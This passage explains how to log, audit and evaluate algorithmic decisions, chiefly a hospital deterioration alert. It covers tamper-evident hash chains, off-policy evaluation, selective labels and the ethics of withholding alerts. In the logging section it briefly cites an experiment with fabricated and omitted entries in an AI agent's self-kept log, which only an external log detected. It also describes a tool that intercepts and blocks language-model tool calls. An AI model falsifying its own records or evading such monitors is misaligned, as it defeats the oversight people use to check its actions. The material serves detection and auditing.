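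The automatic checks missed one problem. Clinical staff noticed on a dashboard that only a small fraction of participants had prompts scheduled on their phones. The algorithm was working properly, but the program that passed on its decisions had stopped waiting before the full schedule arrived and sent blank schedules to some phones. The engineers fixed the program the next business day and documented which participants and decision times it had affected. An analyst with only the algorithm's record would have counted prompts that nobody received. The hospital could make the same mistake if it recorded that the software had sent a call but not whether the pagers received it.

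*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports how the trial's three fallback methods performed.

| Problem | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's service down for two days, twice | 23 and 24 | Phones used the last schedule they had received |
| Failure to read the database, three times | 1, 1 and 5 | Software chose each prompt with a probability of 0.5 |
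| No data on app use, on eight days | 1 each day | Software stored the data but did not learn from it |

The fallbacks kept the prompts coming, but the record then needed a field to identify them. A phone with an old schedule was following a decision from an earlier day, based on earlier inputs. For days further ahead, the software had to guess some inputs, including whether the participant had opened the app. Without that field, an analyst would attribute these decisions to the current policy and treat the guesses as measurements.

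Despite these precautions, an engineering problem caused the software to save the data of 7 of the trial's 79 participants incorrectly. The researchers had to leave these participants out of the analysis, which removed 980 decision points, 140 for each participant. A hospital should therefore check its records while the alert is running, for example by confirming soon after each hour that every patient has a new entry with plausible values in every field.

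### Detecting changes with a hash chain

Records can also change after the software has saved them correctly. The simplest protection is append-only storage, which allows new entries but no edits or deletions. This protection depends on trusting whoever administers the storage. A hash chain makes many alterations detectable even if someone bypasses the append-only restriction.

A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same code. Real hashes are long (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256), so this example uses invented four-character ones:

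1. The software writes "02:00, score 24, no call" and calculates the hash of this entry, which is 7c1e.
2. It writes "03:00, score 48, call", adds 7c1e to the entry, and calculates the hash of the whole, which is b204.
3. It writes "03:01, nurse accepted", adds b204, and calculates the hash again. The result is 59fa.

If someone later changes the 02:00 score from 24 to 14 to make the patient look less ill, the hash of the first entry becomes e83d, but the second entry still contains the original hash, 7c1e. A reviewer who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

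To hide the change, the person would have to put e83d into the second entry, which changes that entry's hash, and then correct the third entry. This is easy for someone who controls the whole database. Wu and colleagues verified a chain of 100,000 entries in 656 milliseconds, and rebuilding one takes about as many hash calculations.

Digital signatures make it harder to alter the entries unnoticed. The software signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A person without the secret key cannot sign altered entries, but an administrator who has it can, so the hospital should also send the latest hash, 59fa, to an outside organisation. If anyone then rewrites the three entries, the chain will no longer end in 59fa.

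| What someone does | Hash chain alone | With signatures | With an outside copy of the latest hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits one old entry | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| Rewrites the chain without the secret key | Not detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| Rewrites the chain with the secret key | Not detectable | Not detectable | Detectable |
| Deletes the newest entries | Not detectable | Not detectable | Detectable |
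| Writes a false entry in the first place | Not detectable | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Never writes the entry | Not detectable | Not detectable | Not detectable |

The outside copy protects only the entries that existed when the hospital sent it. If the hospital sends a hash every hour, someone who takes over the server can alter up to an hour of recent entries and write false new ones. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that for logs on compromised computers, more frequent outside copies shorten the exposed period but do not remove it.

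Nian and colleagues rate protection on a scale from 0 to 3. Level 0 is an ordinary editable log, level 1 is append-only, level 2 adds a hash chain and level 3 adds signatures. Even level 3 does not require an outside copy, so a hospital at that level could still be unable to detect the deletion of last night's entries. Signing old records later does not solve this, because a signature cannot show whether records were changed before they were signed.

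Wu and colleagues require outside copies, storage that nobody can rewrite, and a read-only duplicate for the hospital's oversight staff. They reject a blockchain, a ledger that many parties maintain jointly, because within one hospital it would add cost without making the record more trustworthy. A blockchain might be worthwhile between a hospital and an insurer, since neither controls the other.

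### False and missing entries

Hashes and signatures cannot establish that an entry was true. If the laboratory's analyser reports 4.0 for a patient whose lactate is 1.5, the chain will preserve the incorrect 4.0. For the Lion Air sensor test, a signature could have shown who submitted the photographs of the wrong aircraft, but not whether the engineer had done the test.

Missing entries are just as hard to detect from inside the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28. The paper distinguishes proving a violation from proving compliance. One authentic entry may be enough to show that a system broke a rule, if the reviewer also knows everything the system was permitted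 to do. To show that the system never broke the rule, the reviewer needs independent records in which any violation would have appeared.

A hospital has several such records. The bed list shows which patients were on the ward each hour, so a reviewer can check that each one has an entry. The pager system separately logs messages to the team, and the laboratory keeps its own list of results. An employee who wanted to remove the 03:00 call without a trace would have to alter all of them.

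Numbering the entries also helps, because a missing entry leaves a gap. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes numbering entries separately for each channel through which a software agent acts, such as tool calls and messages to other agents. This works only for channels that someone monitors. If a nurse phones the team directly, the call leaves no gap in the alert's numbering.

A stricter approach is to forbid any action until its record is safely stored. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) studies a system of this kind, and ClinGuard also authorises nothing if it cannot write to its ledger. This is reasonable for a referral, which can wait until an engineer repairs the storage. It would be a bad rule for a deterioration alert, because a full disk could then stop the team from coming. The alert system should call the team first, keep the record in temporary storage on another machine, and notify an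 engineer that the main log is unavailable. The hospital would have to accept a small risk of losing a record to avoid a more serious risk to the patient's life.

### Delay and storage

Nian and colleagues measured the delay from checking and recording actions with Aegis, a tool that some of them built. Aegis intercepts each tool call a language model makes, scans its contents, checks it against the rules, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also produces signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. These times covered extracting the contents, a round trip to the checking service, classification and rule evaluation. Nian and colleagues do not give a separate time for signing or storage.

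This 8.3-millisecond delay is negligible for a language model that takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, or for an hourly alert. It matters slightly more in a car, which travels about 23 centimetres in that time at 100 kilometres an hour. But a braking system can act first and write the record afterwards, provided the record survives a crash.

Wu and colleagues' measurements suggest that writing the entry takes the smallest share of the processing time. The median time to add an entry to the ledger was less than 0.04 milliseconds, and it did not increase as the ledger grew from 100 to 100,000 entries. In the full system with 32 simultaneous users, the median rose to 9.1 milliseconds, compared with 26.8 seconds for the language model. They ran these tests on one workstation, so a busy hospital network could be slower.

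Records of most alerts take up little storage. A 500-bed hospital that runs one calculation per bed every hour makes 12,000 a day, or about 4.4 million a year. At two kilobytes each, a year of records takes up about 9 gigabytes. If a language model makes the decisions and each prompt adds 20 kilobytes, the total is still less than 100 gigabytes. The software can store each policy version once and refer to it from every record.

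A bank that screens millions of payments a day may not want to keep a full record of each one. It could keep full records of every payment it held, every payment that came close to the threshold, and a random 1% of the rest. It would also have to record the sampling rate, so that analysts know each sampled payment represents 100. But if a customer complains about a payment that was neither held nor close to the threshold, the bank will probably have no full record of it.

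### Privacy, access and redaction

A detailed hourly record of every patient's condition is also a privacy risk. Nian and colleagues note that full audit records can conflict with laws that require organisations to collect as little personal data as possible. They suggest recording selectively, restricting access and redacting, but they do not claim to have resolved the conflict and have not established which methods leave enough evidence for an audit.

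ClinGuard limits the data that leaves the hospital's systems. For example, when the software looks up a guideline in an outside tool, it may send the type of ward and the destination but not the patient's name, record number, date of birth or contact details. Its reports of safety incidents contain hashes and rule versions instead of a narrative about the patient. The decision record includes the patient's preferred language and type of insurance, even though a leak would expose them, because the hospital needs them to check whether the system treats some groups worse than others.

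The hospital should identify each patient in the record by a random code and keep the list that connects codes to names in a separate system. Reviewers comparing thousands of alerts need only the codes, but someone investigating a single death will need the name. Replacing the hospital number with its hash protects less than it seems to, because if the numbers have seven digits, anyone can hash all ten million possibilities and look for a match.

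Staff need protection too, since the record shows how quickly each nurse responded and which calls they cancelled. The hospital can let safety reviewers, but not line managers, see these fields, and can log every search of the records so that it can trace misuse. Engineers who maintain the alert should be able to read its records but not delete them.

Removing any part of an entry in a hash chain changes the entry's hash, so hospitals usually keep personal data outside the chain, where they can delete it later. The software hashes the data together with a long random number and puts only that hash in the chain. When the legal retention period ends, the hospital deletes the data and the random number. The chain can still be verified, and nobody can use the remaining hash to test guesses about the patient. But nobody can reconstruct the decision after the deletion, so the hospital should finish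 any open investigation first.

Redacting a field can have the same effect as never recording it. Exact times can help to identify a patient, so a privacy officer might reasonably remove them before sharing records with outside researchers. But without the sample time, the researchers cannot check the six-hour rule. If the officer replaces "sample taken at 02:10" with "sample 50 minutes old", the researchers can still check the rule without learning when the patient fell ill.

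## Recording outcomes that the intervention itself changes

Suppose the team gives the 03:00 patient fluids and antibiotics, and the patient is well the next day. The hospital adds "no transfer to intensive care" to the decision record. Perhaps the call prevented a transfer, or perhaps it was a false alarm and the patient would have recovered anyway. Nobody can tell which from the log, because it contains only what happened after a call and not the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without one. An engineer can rerun the model with a different lactate value, but cannot observe how the same patient would have fared that night without the call.

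This makes a simple count of correct calls misleading. If the hospital counts a call as correct only when the patient later goes to intensive care, every patient the team rescues counts as a false alarm, and the alert appears less accurate the more patients the team rescues. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) warns that many prediction methods make a similar mistake by treating past decisions and later outcomes as independent.

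Findings from before the treatment took effect are more useful for judging a single call. If a blood culture taken on arrival grew bacteria, the patient really was ill, but this does not prove that the call changed the patient's outcome. The record should therefore include what the team found and did, with times, and how the patient fared.

### Late, missing and substitute outcomes

Some outcomes take days to appear. A hospital that reviews each patient after 24 hours will miss a death on day ten, but if it waits two weeks, much else will have happened to the patient. Until the review period ends, the outcome field should be marked "pending", because a blank that the software counts as "no deterioration" would make last night's patients look healthier than last month's.

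Review periods also overlap. With an hourly alert and a 24-hour review period, one cardiac arrest can fall within the review periods of up to 24 decision points, so an analyst who counted records could count it as many as 24 times.

Outcomes can also be missing for reasons connected with the intervention. If the team sends its sickest patients to another hospital whose records the ward cannot see, those patients drop out of the figures and the calls look more successful than they were. As with missing inputs, the record should mark these outcomes as missing, and also give the reason.

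Designers often avoid these problems by using a quick, easily measured substitute that they expect to lead to the outcome they care about. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) studied Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. The researchers considered users' drinking diaries too unreliable to measure drinking over time, partly because people filled in several days at once, so they measured whether users opened the app.

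Each evening at 8 pm, the app chose at random between a standard reminder, a new message and no message. Users opened the app within the hour on about 13% of evenings with the standard reminder, 12% with a new message and 4% with none. After adjustment, a message made opening the app 3.5 times as likely. But in a comparison between groups of users, those who got messages did not keep using the app for significantly longer than those who got none. The trial recruited only 598 of the planned 2,000 users, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Even so, an analyst who measured only whether users opened the app within an hour of each message would have judged the messages successful without knowing whether anyone drank less.

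### Selective labels

Some outcomes are visible only after one of the possible decisions, a problem known as selective labels. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives three examples. A lender sees repayment or default only if it makes the loan, a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if it grants bail, and an employer sees job performance only after hiring. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists others from the research literature, including diagnostic testing, child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation.

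A hospital has this problem whenever it can learn the outcome only by testing. Suppose it wants to know what share of sepsis cases its alert catches. The team tests all 100 patients it visits and finds sepsis in 30. Doctors test only 20 of the other 900 patients and find it in 5. The alert appears to have caught 30 of 35 cases, or 86%. But if all 880 untested patients had sepsis, it caught 30 of 915, or 3%. The true share is surely much closer to 86%, but nobody can tell from the records alone how close.

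Narrowing that range requires assumptions about why doctors tested some patients and not others. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only partial answers when decision-makers could see information missing from the record, such as how a patient looked. It gets a single answer by assuming that the choice was effectively random among people with the same recorded inputs, and that everyone had some chance of either decision.

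The second of these often fails. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections for biased samples often do not work on selective labels, even if the record contains everything the experts saw. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, there are no tested patients of that kind to represent the untested ones. They propose adding data based on the experts' judgment in cases where experts decide consistently. This is sensible where the experts are right, but it would preserve any mistake they all make.

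### Weighting outcomes by propensity

The most reliable way to estimate what would have happened under the other decision is to randomize some of the decisions and record the probabilities. Suppose the hospital tries this with 1,000 patients, making one decision for each. The software calls the team with probability 0.9 for each of the 500 high-risk patients and 0.1 for each of the 500 low-risk patients.

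| Group | Deteriorated after a call | Deteriorated without a call |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 90 of 450 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Low risk | 1 of 50 (2%) | 18 of 450 (4%) |
| Everyone | 91 of 500 (18.2%) | 38 of 500 (7.6%) |

In each group, patients who got a call deteriorated half as often as those who didn't. Calls look harmful in the bottom row because nine in ten of the patients who got one were already at high risk.

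Inverse propensity weighting corrects this. It weights each patient by one divided by the propensity, which is the probability that the policy would choose the action it took. High-risk patients had a 0.1 chance of getting no call, so each of the 50 who got none counts as ten patients.

To estimate what would happen if the team called everyone, the analyst uses only the patients who got a call. The 90 high-risk patients who deteriorated count as 90 / 0.9 = 100, and the one low-risk patient counts as 1 / 0.1 = 10. That makes 110 of 1,000, or 11%. To estimate what would happen with no calls, the analyst uses only the patients who didn't get one. This gives 20 / 0.1 = 200 high-risk patients and 18 / 0.9 = 20 low-risk patients, or 22%. The calls therefore halve the rate of deterioration.

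The general formula for the average outcome under a policy π is

$$\widehat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}\,y_i$$

Here *n* is the number of records. In record *i*, *x* stands for the inputs, *a* for the action and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the patient deteriorated and 0 if not. The denominator *p* is the logged propensity, and the numerator is the probability that policy π would have taken the same action.

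The formula also works for policies that no one has tried. For a policy that calls the team for every high-risk patient and no one else, the estimated deterioration rate is (90 / 0.9 + 18 / 0.9) / 1,000, or 12%. Compared with no calls, those 500 calls would prevent 100 deteriorations, and calling for the 500 low-risk patients as well would prevent only 10 more. A committee choosing a threshold needs this comparison and could not have got it from the raw rates.

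Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate the results of another. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) provides data for checking how well it works. For a week in 2019, the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN picked some recommendations at random and others with a learning algorithm, and saved the probability of each choice. Visitors clicked on 0.35% of the random recommendations and 0.50% of the algorithm's. Researchers can estimate one policy's click rate from the other's log and compare the estimate with the actual rate. Hospitals can rarely make this comparison because they seldom run two policies side by side.

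### What the weights assume

The estimates of 11% and 22% are valid only if two conditions hold. First, every action the new policy might take must have had some chance of being taken under the old one, which statisticians call overlap. Second, the action must have been random given the recorded inputs. The second condition holds if software makes the choice with a known probability, but not if a nurse decides whom to call about, because she may act on a patient's grey skin or confused speech, which also predict deterioration but are not in the inputs.

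One patient's call must also not affect another patient's outcome. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, consider this assumption reasonable for a page with a single recommendation but not for a social network. It is doubtful in a hospital with one rapid response team. If the software called for all 1,000 patients, the team would arrive late for many of them, and the true rate would probably be higher than 11%.

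Overrides change what the method measures but do not invalidate it. If nurses cancel a tenth of the calls, the method measures the effect of sending a call, cancelled or not, rather than the effect of a visit from the team.

### Policies that never vary their action

Under the hospital's original points rule, every propensity is 1. The log therefore contains no patient with a score of 48 who got no call, so weighting cannot estimate how patients with that score would do without one.

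The formula gives no warning when this happens. Suppose the software had called all 500 high-risk patients and none of the low-risk ones. An analyst estimating the result of making no calls would have only the low-risk patients to go on, of whom 20 deteriorated. The formula would return 20 of 1,000, or 2%, instead of 22%, and more records would not shrink the error. Douglas and colleagues show that this error equals the total contribution of the actions the old policy never took. Here, half the patients are at high risk and 40% of them would deteriorate without a call, which accounts for the missing 20 percentage points.

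The same problem affects small changes to the threshold. If the committee wants to lower it from 35 to 30, it can see from the log how patients who scored between 30 and 35 fared without a call, but not how they would have fared with one.

### Rare actions, clipping and doubly robust estimates

Even with overlap, an estimate can depend on very few patients. In the worked example, the 22% estimate depends mostly on the 20 high-risk patients who deteriorated without a call. If five more such patients had deteriorated by chance, the estimate would have risen to 27%. The same increase among high-risk patients who got a call would have raised the other estimate only from 11% to 11.6%.

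The standard error, the typical size of such chance variation, is about 4.4 percentage points for the estimate without calls and 1.4 points for the estimate with them. The 11-point benefit has a standard error of 4.7 points, so it is a little more than twice its standard error. This is reasonable evidence that calls help, but weak evidence of how much they help.

Analysts often limit the variation by clipping, or capping the largest weights. With a cap of 5, each high-risk patient without a call counts as 5 patients instead of 10. This roughly halves the standard error, but the estimate without calls falls from 22% to 12%, while the estimate with calls falls only from 11% to 10.5%. The estimated benefit of calls therefore shrinks from 11 percentage points to 1.5. Clipping can be worthwhile when a few extreme weights dominate thousands of records, but an audit should report both the cap and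 the unclipped result.

A doubly robust estimate is usually a better remedy. It starts from a model's predictions of the outcome and uses the weighted records to correct them:

$$\widehat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat q(x_i,\pi)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}\bigl(y_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

The first term is the predicted outcome under the new policy, and the bracket at the end is the prediction error for the action the old policy took.

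Suppose the model predicts that 30% of high-risk patients deteriorate without a call, when the true figure is 40%, and correctly predicts 4% for low-risk patients. The predictions alone give an estimate of 17%. Among the 50 high-risk patients without a call, the model predicted 15 deteriorations, but 20 occurred. Each of the five extra deteriorations counts ten times, which adds 50 in 1,000, or 5 points, and raises the estimate to 22%. The standard error falls from 4.4 points to about 3.6, because the large weights now multiply prediction errors instead of whole outcomes.

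The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right answer as long as either the predictions or the propensities are right. A hospital that logged its propensities correctly meets this condition. However, Saito and colleagues add that the method can be less accurate than plain weighting when the prediction model is poor.

### Choosing the probabilities in advance

Douglas and colleagues ask which probabilities the old policy should have used to make its log as informative as possible, whereas most researchers in off-policy evaluation take the log as given and look for a better formula. In one of Douglas and colleagues' simulations, a platform chose among 10,000 recommendations and wanted to evaluate a policy that picks from the ten best. A log of 1,000 recommendations drawn from the ten that looked most promising gave as accurate an estimate as a log of 100,000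 drawn from all 10,000.

Choosing uniformly at random is best only if the designer knows nothing about the outcomes or about the policy to be evaluated. If the designer knows both, the best probabilities are

$$\pi_{\text{log}}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid x)\,\sqrt{\mu(a,x)}$$

where μ is the chance of the outcome after action *a*. Suppose users play one song 90% of the times they see it and another song 10% of the times, and the policy under evaluation recommends the unpopular song nine times in ten. The best log would show the popular song 25% of the time, not 10%. The designer has to balance actions that often produce the outcome against actions that the new policy will take, which Douglas and colleagues call the reward–coverage tradeoff. When outcome estimates are noisy, they recommend pulling them towards the average before using the formula.

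The formula also benefits a streaming service's users, who see more of what they like while the log builds up. Patients get no similar benefit at a hospital whose recorded outcome is deterioration. If the analyst wants to compare calling for everyone with calling for no one, and weights the two policies equally, the software would call for only 41% of high-risk patients under the formula. If she counts patients who stay well instead, it would call for 54%. In both cases, about half of the high-risk patients would get no call, in order to make the estimate precise.

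Douglas and colleagues derive a probability above which including an action is certain to reduce the total error, compared with never taking it. For leaving high-risk patients without a call, that probability is about 0.5%. Such a low figure shows how bad it is never to vary an action, although an estimate made at that rate would still be nearly worthless, with a standard error of about 20 points. They also note that the log needs to cover only the actions that the policies under evaluation might take, so a hospital choosing between thresholds of 30 and 40 doesn't need to vary its decisions for patients outside that range.

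Their proofs and simulations cover binary outcomes and plain weighting. They have not yet tested the designs in a field experiment and leave doubly robust estimates for later work.

### Micro-randomised trials

Health apps can vary their actions much more freely than hospitals. In a micro-randomised trial, such as the Drink Less trial, software randomises each participant again at every decision point, often several times a day, with fixed probabilities. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (2025) explains that these trials measure short-term responses to individual prompts and how those responses vary with time and circumstances, whereas an ordinary trial measures the average effect of a whole programme.

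*Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind among people with high blood pressure. Participants wore a smartwatch and used an app for six months. Four times a day, the software had a 0.25 probability of sending a prompt, which was equally likely to suggest moving or eating less salt. It tailored the prompts to things like the weather and the participant's shopping day. The trial produced 187,517 decision points from 287 people.

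The researchers chose a short-term outcome for each type of prompt. For activity prompts it was the number of steps in the next 60 minutes, and for diet prompts it was the number of lower-salt foods participants recorded in the app over the next 24 hours. The researchers analysed steps only when the watch had recorded a heartbeat in the half hour before the decision point, because a watch on a bedside table would otherwise look like a person sitting still.

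Neither prompt had a clear effect on its intended outcome. Step counts were 1.01 times as high after an activity prompt as without one (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.04), and the ratio for lower-salt choices was 0.93 (0.83 to 1.04). But diet prompts nearly doubled app use in the following hour. The Drink Less messages had a similar effect, though that trial had no reliable measure of drinking. This trial did record food choices, and the extra app use brought no clear increase in lower-salt choices.

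The app and prompts together had increased activity and reduced salt intake in the larger trial, though they did not lower blood pressure. Golbus and colleagues suggest that the rest of the app may have produced these changes, or that the prompts worked too slowly for a 60-minute measurement to detect. Any trial with this design can miss slow effects. A longer measurement period would catch them, but later prompts would fall within it. Even with a 24-hour period, the researchers had to leave out 22.6% of decision points in the diet analysis because prompts overlapped.

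Repeated decisions also make weighting harder. If a patient has a 0.1 chance of no call at each of three hourly decision points, the chance of no call at all three is 0.001, and a patient who gets no calls is weighted as 1,000 patients. For an hourly hospital alert, measuring the effect of calling now instead of an hour later is more realistic than measuring the effect of a whole night without calls.

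### When random withholding is ethical

A missed call might harm a patient, unlike a missed walking prompt. In the worked example, 129 patients deteriorated, compared with an estimated 120 if the software had called for every high-risk patient and no one else. On those figures, the hospital learned how well its calls work, but about nine more patients deteriorated than otherwise would have.

Nobody knew the figures beforehand, though, and random withholding is easiest to defend when informed clinicians do not know whether the intervention helps. Confidence can be misleading, as alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, show. In The BMJ's *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (2021), the kidney specialist F. Perry Wilson recalls that he and his fellow trainees used to feel that an earlier call might have let them prevent dialysis or death, so an automatic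 alert seemed an obvious solution. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, 7 of 10 non-randomised studies of such alerts reported better outcomes.

In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues then randomised patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island, so that clinicians received alerts about some patients and not others. The trial was classed as minimal risk and went ahead without individual consent. According to the NHS's summary, which covers 6,030 patients, 21.3% of those with alerts got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of those without. Physician's Weekly reports that the alerts did lead to more tests and better documentation. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without.

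That last result comes from a subgroup and may be due partly to chance. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a later review of 13 studies, found that alerts were not linked to lower mortality but were linked to slower progression of the injury. Still, the trial undermines the assumption that patients without an alert are the ones at risk. If the deaths were a real effect, randomly withholding alerts protected the patients who didn't get them, and hospitals that turned the alerts on without randomizing would never have noticed the harm.

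It also undermines the idea that such trials need little supervision. In *Researchers and IRBs reconsider minimal risk after trial results*, Wilson says it can be "hard to know in the absence of data" whether a study is minimal risk. An outside safety board was to review a later study at set points and decide whether it should continue.

A hospital that wants to withhold calls at random should get approval from an ethics committee, leave staff free to call the team themselves, and appoint someone independent who can stop the trial. It should also stop withholding calls once the answer is clear. If a trial has shown that calls halve deterioration in high-risk patients, it would be wrong to withhold more of them to make the estimate more precise.

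The argument depends on who bears the risk. A bank can let a small random share of suspicious payments through and refund any customer who loses money. A carmaker can't compensate a pedestrian in a comparable way, and braking almost certainly helps once a collision is imminent, so the carmaker should test its braking system on a track or in simulation.

### Evidence without withholding calls from the sickest

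As a compromise, the hospital could randomise only borderline cases. It could call with probability 0.5 for scores between 30 and 40, always call above 40 and never call below 30. The 03:00 patient, who scored 48, would get a call. Clinicians are least certain about borderline patients, who are also the ones a change of threshold would affect. The results would not show how much calls help patients like the one at 03:00, but nobody is proposing to stop calling for them.

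Staggered rollout introduces the alert on one ward after another, so wards still waiting serve as a comparison. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* describes such a plan for six medical units of a 605-bed US hospital. Every unit eventually gets the alert, which makes the delay easier to justify, particularly if the hospital could not train all its staff at once anyway. But other things change over the same months, and the effects of a winter outbreak or a new head nurse can be mistaken for effects of the alert, especially with only a few wards. *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients* cites a staggered trial in which a programme for acute kidney injury improved recognition of the condition and shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths within 30 days.

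In silent running, the software calculates scores and saves the decisions it would have made but shows them to nobody. Because the alert cannot affect outcomes during this period, the hospital can measure what share of high scores belong to patients who deteriorate under ordinary care. The "3 in 10" on the nurse's screen should come from such a period. Silent running cannot show whether calls help, and its figures will go out of date as patients and treatments change. The hospital needs to collect these figures before launch, because calls will affect outcomes afterwards.

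A threshold comparison works even for a rule that always takes the same action for a given score. Patients who score 34 and 36 are nearly alike, and often differ only by a small measurement error, but only one gets a call. A sudden difference in outcomes at 35 is therefore probably due to the call.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used this method on a real deterioration alert at Stanford Hospital. The software calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes from 31 measurements. When the score reached the threshold of 65, the software alerted the patient's nurse and doctor, who were to meet and work through a checklist. Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold.

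At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients who needed the rapid response team, went to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 percentage points, and it contained zero when the researchers included patients whose scores were more than 9 points from the threshold. The estimated change in deaths was close to zero (−0.4 percentage points, with an interval from −6.4 to 5.6). Staff decide whether to call the team or move a patient to intensive care, so part of the reduction could reflect a change in those decisions rather than in how ill the patients were.

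Gallo and colleagues found that patients' age and other illnesses did not jump at a score of 65, and they saw no sign that anyone had pushed scores across the threshold. The second check matters in any hospital where staff can see the score, since a worried nurse might keep retaking a pulse until the total passes the threshold. They also repeated the analysis on silent scores, from before the alert started and from other units. They found no significant difference at 65, as one would expect if the alert caused the difference seen once it was in use.

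The result applies only to patients near the threshold of 65, so the hospital could not use it to predict the effect of a threshold of 50. The database also mixed real alerts with silent test alerts that no clinician had seen, and the researchers could not reliably separate them. Nor could they tell which patients were receiving only comfort care at the time and so were not supposed to trigger an alert. They kept both groups in the analysis, and expected that including the comfort-care patients would, if anything, make the alert's effect look smaller. A field marking each alert as live or silent, and another marking patients whom the policy excluded, would have solved both problems.

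## Auditing past interventions from the log

An audit of the hospital's alert uses the decision records to check whether the software followed its policy and whether that policy and the staff's response served the patients. The steps require different people with different access to the data.

| Step | Who does it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the records | Analyst | Coded records of every decision point, and the hospital's lists of cardiac arrests and intensive care transfers |
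| Replay the decisions | Engineer who does not maintain the alert | Recorded inputs and every stored policy version |
| Check written rules | Analyst and resuscitation committee | Records, and the rules in force on each date |
| Examine overrides | Doctors, nurses and software analysts | Override reasons and comments, and interviews with staff |
| Compare groups | Statistician | Outcomes, and patients' age, sex, ethnicity and language |
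| Trace a harmful case | Safety investigator | The patient's name and notes, and the laboratory and pager logs |
| Report and follow up | Committee with authority to change the alert | Findings without the names of patients or nurses |

The engineers who built the alert should answer questions, but they should not choose the records or write the conclusions.

### Sampling, replay and written rules

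A 500-bed hospital produces about 360,000 records a month. A computer can replay all of them, but people can read only a few hundred. If a reviewer reads 300 random records and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or 3,600 errors a month. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

A random sample also contains few patients who deteriorated. The analyst should therefore add every call and every override, then review the 24 hours of records before each cardiac arrest and intensive care transfer. She should calculate error rates from the random sample alone, because problems are more common in the added records.

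Replaying the 03:00 record with version 3.2 of the points rule should give a score of 48. If it gives 38, the record is probably missing the heart rate the software used, which was worth ten points. Auditors should resolve such mismatches first, because every later step relies on the record. The inputs can be wrong even when the score matches, so the engineer also has to compare them with the laboratory's own list.

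The auditor next checks whether the calls followed the written rules, such as the ban on calls based on a lactate sample more than six hours old. Suppose that 372 of 400 calls complied, 12 broke the rule, and 16 records have no sample time. The auditor should report that between 3% and 7% of calls broke the rule. If she counted the 16 as compliant, the hospital could improve its figures by recording fewer sample times.

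### Learning from overrides

Liu and colleagues automated part of the search for bad alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They used the center's alert log for 2019 and 2020, which held 2,991,823 firings of 139 alerts. Users accepted 12.3% of these firings. For each firing, the researchers collected 2,689 features that existed before the alert appeared, such as the patient's diagnoses and the user's department.

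They trained models to predict whether the user would accept the alert. The best had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.919, meaning it had a 91.9% chance of scoring a randomly chosen accepted alert above a randomly chosen unaccepted one. Random guessing would give 50%. The researchers then used explanation methods to extract if-then rules from the models. For example, if users hardly ever accept a breast cancer screening alert for hospice patients, the software suggests not showing the alert for those patients.

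Each suggestion had to pass seven statistical tests. One required that users had not accepted more than 98% of the firings it would remove. Another allowed for small numbers. In the researchers' illustration, 1,000 firings for hospice patients led to 16 acceptances. If every acceptance rate *p* was equally likely beforehand, then afterwards

$$p\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1+16,\;1+984)$$

which gives a probability of 0.782 that the true rate is 2% or lower. The test required more than 0.5.

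In all, 1,727 suggestions passed. The researchers compared them with the hospital's log of changes to its alerts and asked clinicians about others. They judged 96 helpful, or about one in 18. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes that staff had already made, and 20 were new. Another 425 concerned alerts that the hospital had since retired, so not all the remaining suggestions were mistakes, but someone still had to sort through the list.

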